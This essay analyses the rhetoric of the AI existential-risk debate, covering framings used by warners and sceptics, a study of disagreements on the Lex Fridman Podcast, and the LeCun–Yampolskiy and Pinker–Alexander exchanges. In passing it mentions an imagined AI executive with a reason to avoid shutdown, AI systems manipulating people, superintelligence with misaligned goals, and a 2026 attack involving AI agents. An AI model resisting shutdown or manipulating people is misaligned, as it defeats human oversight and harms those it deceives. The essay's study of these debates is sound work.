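Members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, criticised how people were discussing AI risk. A journalist had asked them about Coxon at an event in New York during the General Assembly, and The Standard printed their answers. Joelle Barral, also a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much.

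Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted a discussion that separates what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He pointed out that when one side starts "shouting very loudly", the other can do the same. His objection carries particular weight because he signed the extinction statement of 2023 and has put the risk at about 20%, so he can't have been dismissing the danger. Barral's remark is easier to discount because her employer benefits from calm. Coxon's post would partly meet Bengio's standard. He reported what his colleagues believed, which he was in a position to know, and went beyond the evidence mainly by attributing that belief to everyone who builds AI.

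In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also objects to describing AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on what developers and governments do, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

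In the same essay he proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Large companies could afford assessments, audits and evaluators fairly easily, so Anthropic's support for them does little to answer the charge of regulatory capture. But speed limits would restrict what thezvi identifies as the company's main plan for staying ahead. If Congress drafts limits that bind Anthropic more tightly than its rivals and the company still supports them, the charge will be much harder to sustain.

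## The framings that recur, and how they differ by speaker

Amodei's complaint about "grim cosmic dice" was about a comparison, and comparisons have been important in this dispute since at least 2015. People who warn of catastrophe and people who doubt it each rely on a few of them, along with some standard disclaimers and accusations. A framing may contain an argument about machines, but it may also raise the speaker's standing or lower an opponent's, even when the argument is bad.

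### How warnings sound respectable

The 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that associates the speaker with epidemiologists and arms negotiators rather than novelists. It also treats extinction as a realistic risk. A week later, the education company DeepLearning.AI published a letter, *Existential Risk?*, which implies the opposite by asking for a conversation about "the realistic risks" instead.

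Researchers writing for colleagues more often use technical terms, such as "accidents" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which make them sound like engineers discussing faults. Organisations that want public attention tend to rely on the credibility of eminent signatories, as the Center for AI Safety did. Signing as a group also protects the signatories, because a critic can't easily dismiss one of them as a crank.

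Individuals are freer to state a percentage, such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade. A number tells listeners more than "serious risk" would and makes the speaker sound precise and accountable, but it can also lead people to trust the estimate more than they should. *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (Zuesse, 2026) reproduces a CNN interview whose host had pressed Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the risk of extinction within ten years. Claude answered 2 to 5%, but nobody on the programme could have said where that range came from.

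Company staff also assure listeners that they aren't selling anything, as Jacob Coxon did when he denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. A professor with no product has less need to say this. Someone who was marketing could make the same denial, so the equity Coxon probably gave up is better evidence of his sincerity. Mary Phuong helped her audience more by telling them to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

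### How doubters answer

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collected the names that doubters had given to the worry, including "crypto-religious", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Comparisons with films and religion make doubters look like the only scientists in the conversation and let them avoid discussing machines. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* opened its reply to Coxon with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who foresaw it and didn't help to build it. The case for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it. The comparison with religion is fair in one respect, because uneventful years can't disprove a prophecy of doom that has no date.

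Researchers who say the danger is too far away to worry about present themselves as knowing how hard the engineering is. The famous example is Andrew Ng's comparison of such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a sequel to the 2021 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote a reply that a better analogy would be moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe. They also quote Michael Littman, whom Gates later interviewed. In 2015 he compared designing safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman's argument is harder to answer because it is about whether early work is useful, as well as when the danger will arrive. It is much weaker now that researchers have capable agents to experiment on.

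Another objection is that the people who warn don't build AI systems. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand that biological weapons could cause a pandemic. Outsiders can recognize a danger, but people who build the systems may still know more about how likely it is. The objection is harder to sustain now that Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of company employees are also worried, and critics usually question insiders' motives instead. Defector suggested marketing and "ego gratification" as motives. Critics also questioned Coxon's seniority. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted his expertise.

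Together, these objections disqualify almost anyone who might warn about the risk, outsiders because they don't know enough and insiders because they have something to sell. Yampolskiy dismisses skeptics in much the same way. He discounts web developers and psychologists as non-experts, most AI researchers as the "wrong experts", and anyone whose career depends on AI as having a conflict of interest. That leaves mainly safety researchers, who mostly agree with him.

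*How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes a related habit, which Singal calls the "Weirdo Argument". Many people who worry about AI come from the rationalist movement, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, and some of them live unconventionally. In a *New York Times* column, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributed apocalyptic talk among AI leaders to this background and contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. He is right about Huang, but part of Newport's argument is sound. If AI leaders talk this way because they have long belonged to the same circle, their agreement doesn't show that they have seen evidence the public hasn't. That makes their testimony weaker evidence, but it doesn't settle how large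 the risk is.

Critics who appeal to present harms, such as Timnit Gebru, speak for people AI has already hurt, which makes talk of extinction look self-indulgent. Some of them object to how the press decides who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where journalists believe insiders of every kind and put critics in a "sceptics box".

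### What the two sides actually dispute

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons for disagreement rather than the labels. The study was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. It covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except for two that were unavailable. The episodes are long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

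Language models did most of the reading. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and GPT-4.1 checked the summaries against the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. For example, "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs" counts as a current fact, and "AI systems will keep improving" as a forecast.

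This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, excluded pairs from the same speaker, and classified 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They searched those pairs for the specific claims that conflicted, and labeled a conflict a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences.

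| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked mostly about present facts but disagreed mostly about causes and predictions. The rest of their disagreements were about definitions. The most common pessimistic story was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon.

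Pessimistic conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average across all topics. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. People might well give more reasons when they expect to sound odd, but a prediction of catastrophe may simply need more steps.

### Yann LeCun's reasons and his rhetoric

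One of the study's examples contrasts Yann LeCun with Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and can be managed through countermeasures and gradual development, with superintelligence emerging slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. He argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single developer would keep a decisive lead. He also expects that if someone's AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will be at least as smart and will block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

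LeCun also doubts that machines would seek power. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, he writes that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build this desire into machines. He then considers the objection that such drives could arise by themselves, so that a robot sent for coffee would destroy everything in its path. He answers that the robot's designers would have to be both "extremely talented engineers" and "extremely stupid and careless engineers".

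The joke makes the worry sound like an insult to engineers, but its underlying argument is that people skilled enough to build such a robot would be skilled enough to restrain it. Gates's imaginary AI chief executive, which had a reason to avoid shutdown despite its careful instructions, illustrates why this may be wrong. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also counts against LeCun's argument, because talented engineers built those agents, and Singal notes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. But the attack fits LeCun's expectation that failures will come while people can still recover from them.

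Yampolskiy thinks recovery is irrelevant, since extinction allows no second chance. He compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Even a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year adds up to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). But "nobody can guarantee safety" is a weaker claim than "safety will probably fail", and LeCun could accept the weaker claim. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men differ at root over how gradually AI will improve, whether its failures will be recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that happens only once.

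### How reliable the analyses are

Two doctoral students checked the reasoning that the models had extracted from the same 30 summaries in November 2025 and June 2026. One or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning in the November output and 4 of 200 in the June output. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check the later step of deciding which claims clash. The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, by guests whom one host chose. Koçak and colleagues allowed for the small number of conclusions by resampling conclusions instead of pairs when they calculated their margins of error.

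Koçak and colleagues cite independent support for their main result. A project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months also traced the disagreement more to causal beliefs and forecasts than to morals. We would expect this if the disagreement is honest, but a guest who exaggerated the risk to please a funder, or played it down to please an employer, would also offer causal claims and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from what speakers privately think.

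Working without a sample, Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments against the existential risk view, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They rewrote each as numbered premises and asked whether the premises were true and the conclusion followed. The method is good at finding missing steps. For instance, even if talk of extinction did attract investment, that wouldn't show that it distracts from present harms, because the money could also pay for work on those harms.

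The weakness of Swoboda and colleagues' paper is that it reconstructs a plausible line of thought without claiming that any particular critic holds it, so its refutation may not apply to a critic with a better version of the argument. They also chose the three arguments they believed to be most popular without counting how often each is made. They observe that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, which is easier to verify, and they give examples from Yoshua Bengio as well as from critics.

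Yampolskiy's catalogue is the least reliable guide to what sceptics think. It sorts some 35 objections under six headings, and he rejects nearly all of them, usually in a few sentences. He calls some opponents deniers and likens the industry to tobacco companies. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that nobody gets to "vote on reality or truth", but he opens the paper by citing open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence of a consensus. In the sequel, which is no more neutral, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they have no category for a sound objection. They promise to reveal critics' motivations but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on hidden motivations.

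The catalogue is still useful as a record of advice to stay silent. Under the heading "Keep it Quiet", Yampolskiy describes the view that public discussion of AI risk could endanger research funding, invite regulation and bring on another "AI winter", a period of scarce funding for the field. He reports that senior researchers, worried that an earlier paper on deliberately malevolent AI would affect funding, contacted the people who wrote it. Another objection on his list is "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me".

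These are more direct signs of pressure than most surveys and interviews have produced, but he doesn't name the senior researchers or say how many there were. Like LeCun's old complaint that hype had killed AI, the advice about funding protects the field more than the speaker's reputation, so it isn't quite stigma.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker refused but replied in writing on 26 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but thinks "doomerism may be counterproductive". According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He also admits that he underestimated language models and did not foresee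 how recklessly companies would release them.

Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep increasing until it becomes omniscience. He sees intelligence as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* quotes an earlier version of this argument, in which Pinker compares general intelligence to a magazine's overall rating for cars. He grants that cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension, but argues that the rating doesn't explain how an engine works and that extending it to an imaginary "supervehicle" is fantasy.

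Alexander answers that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He cites research finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, but it doesn't show how far AI will improve or that a smarter machine would want power. Pinker separately objects in his letter that doom scenarios depend on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate.

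Alexander also reviews the doubts Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how much language models would improve. This falls between argument and personal attack. A run of wrong predictions is a fair reason to put less trust in someone's next prediction about capabilities, but it has little bearing on what capable machines would do.

Other passages are only about standing. Alexander calls Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy watching Pinker "squirm" while reconciling it with his status as a leading public intellectual. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces earlier remarks in which Pinker says that people who discuss the threat share a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

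He reasonably objects to building a long chain of reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". If a catastrophe requires five independent steps and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the risk is only that low if there is a single route to disaster. With three independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.168)³, or about 42%. Counting the assumptions in one story therefore isn't enough to dismiss the risk.

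Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". The reported numbers give this put-down some support. IT之家 put Alexander's estimate of extinction at 20%, and Robbins put it at 25 to 30% two months later. Alexander may have changed his mind, or the two sources may be reporting answers to different questions.

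Robbins also observes that both men consider AI dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. The promotional text for Pinker's next interview, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), includes the question of where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from, followed by his Harvard chair, his academy membership and the two times he was a Pulitzer finalist. His research on language and cognition is relevant to what intelligence is, but the honors are there to lend authority, as are the names under the extinction statement.

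### The cases compared

How people receive a warning depends on more than its wording. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that William Saunders, Steve Adler and Mrinank Sharma had made moves similar to Coxon's but drawn far less attention, and suggests that the Hugging Face attack or a famous mathematical result had made the public more willing to listen. In the table below, texts that involved many signatories or a company's lawyers use milder words than individuals do. What each speaker stood to lose or gain is mostly inferred from their position, since few have said what they lost by speaking.

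| Speaker | Audience | Named? | Cost or gain from speaking | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2015 open letter | Researchers, funders, press | Yes | Little cost; research grants followed | Mild: "potential pitfalls" |
| Andrew Ng, 2015 | Press | Yes | Little cost; calm suited his employer | Strong dismissal |
| *Concrete Problems* team, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Yes | Acceptance by colleagues | Mild: "accidents" |
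| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Survey team | No | About $50; no effect on standing | Median of 10%, including disempowerment |
| Gates's interviewees, 2022 | One interviewer, later readers | Mostly not | Little of either | Mixed, with many objections |
| Signatories of the extinction statement, 2023 | Governments, public | Yes | Cheap for executives; riskier for professors with sceptical colleagues | Strong noun, no probability |
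| "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Companies, public | 7 of 13 | Possible retaliation | Extinction as one risk among several |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | General readers, officials | Yes | Sales and attention; some ridicule | Near certainty |
| July letter signatories, 2026 | US government | 867 of 1,134 | Small cost, since company leaders agreed | Mild: "deliberately pace" |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Public | Yes | Probably lost millions in equity; gained fame | "Could kill us all", no probability |
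| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Public | Yes | Awkward for his employer; kept his job | More than 10% in a decade |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Investors | Company | Legal protection; may deter buyers | "Existential", but partly attributed to others |
| Yann LeCun | Podcast listeners, social media | Yes | Calm suits his AI company | Risks "overstated and manageable" |
| Steven Pinker, 2026 | Magazine readers | Yes | Attention; attacks on his reputation | Dangers real, doom exaggerated |
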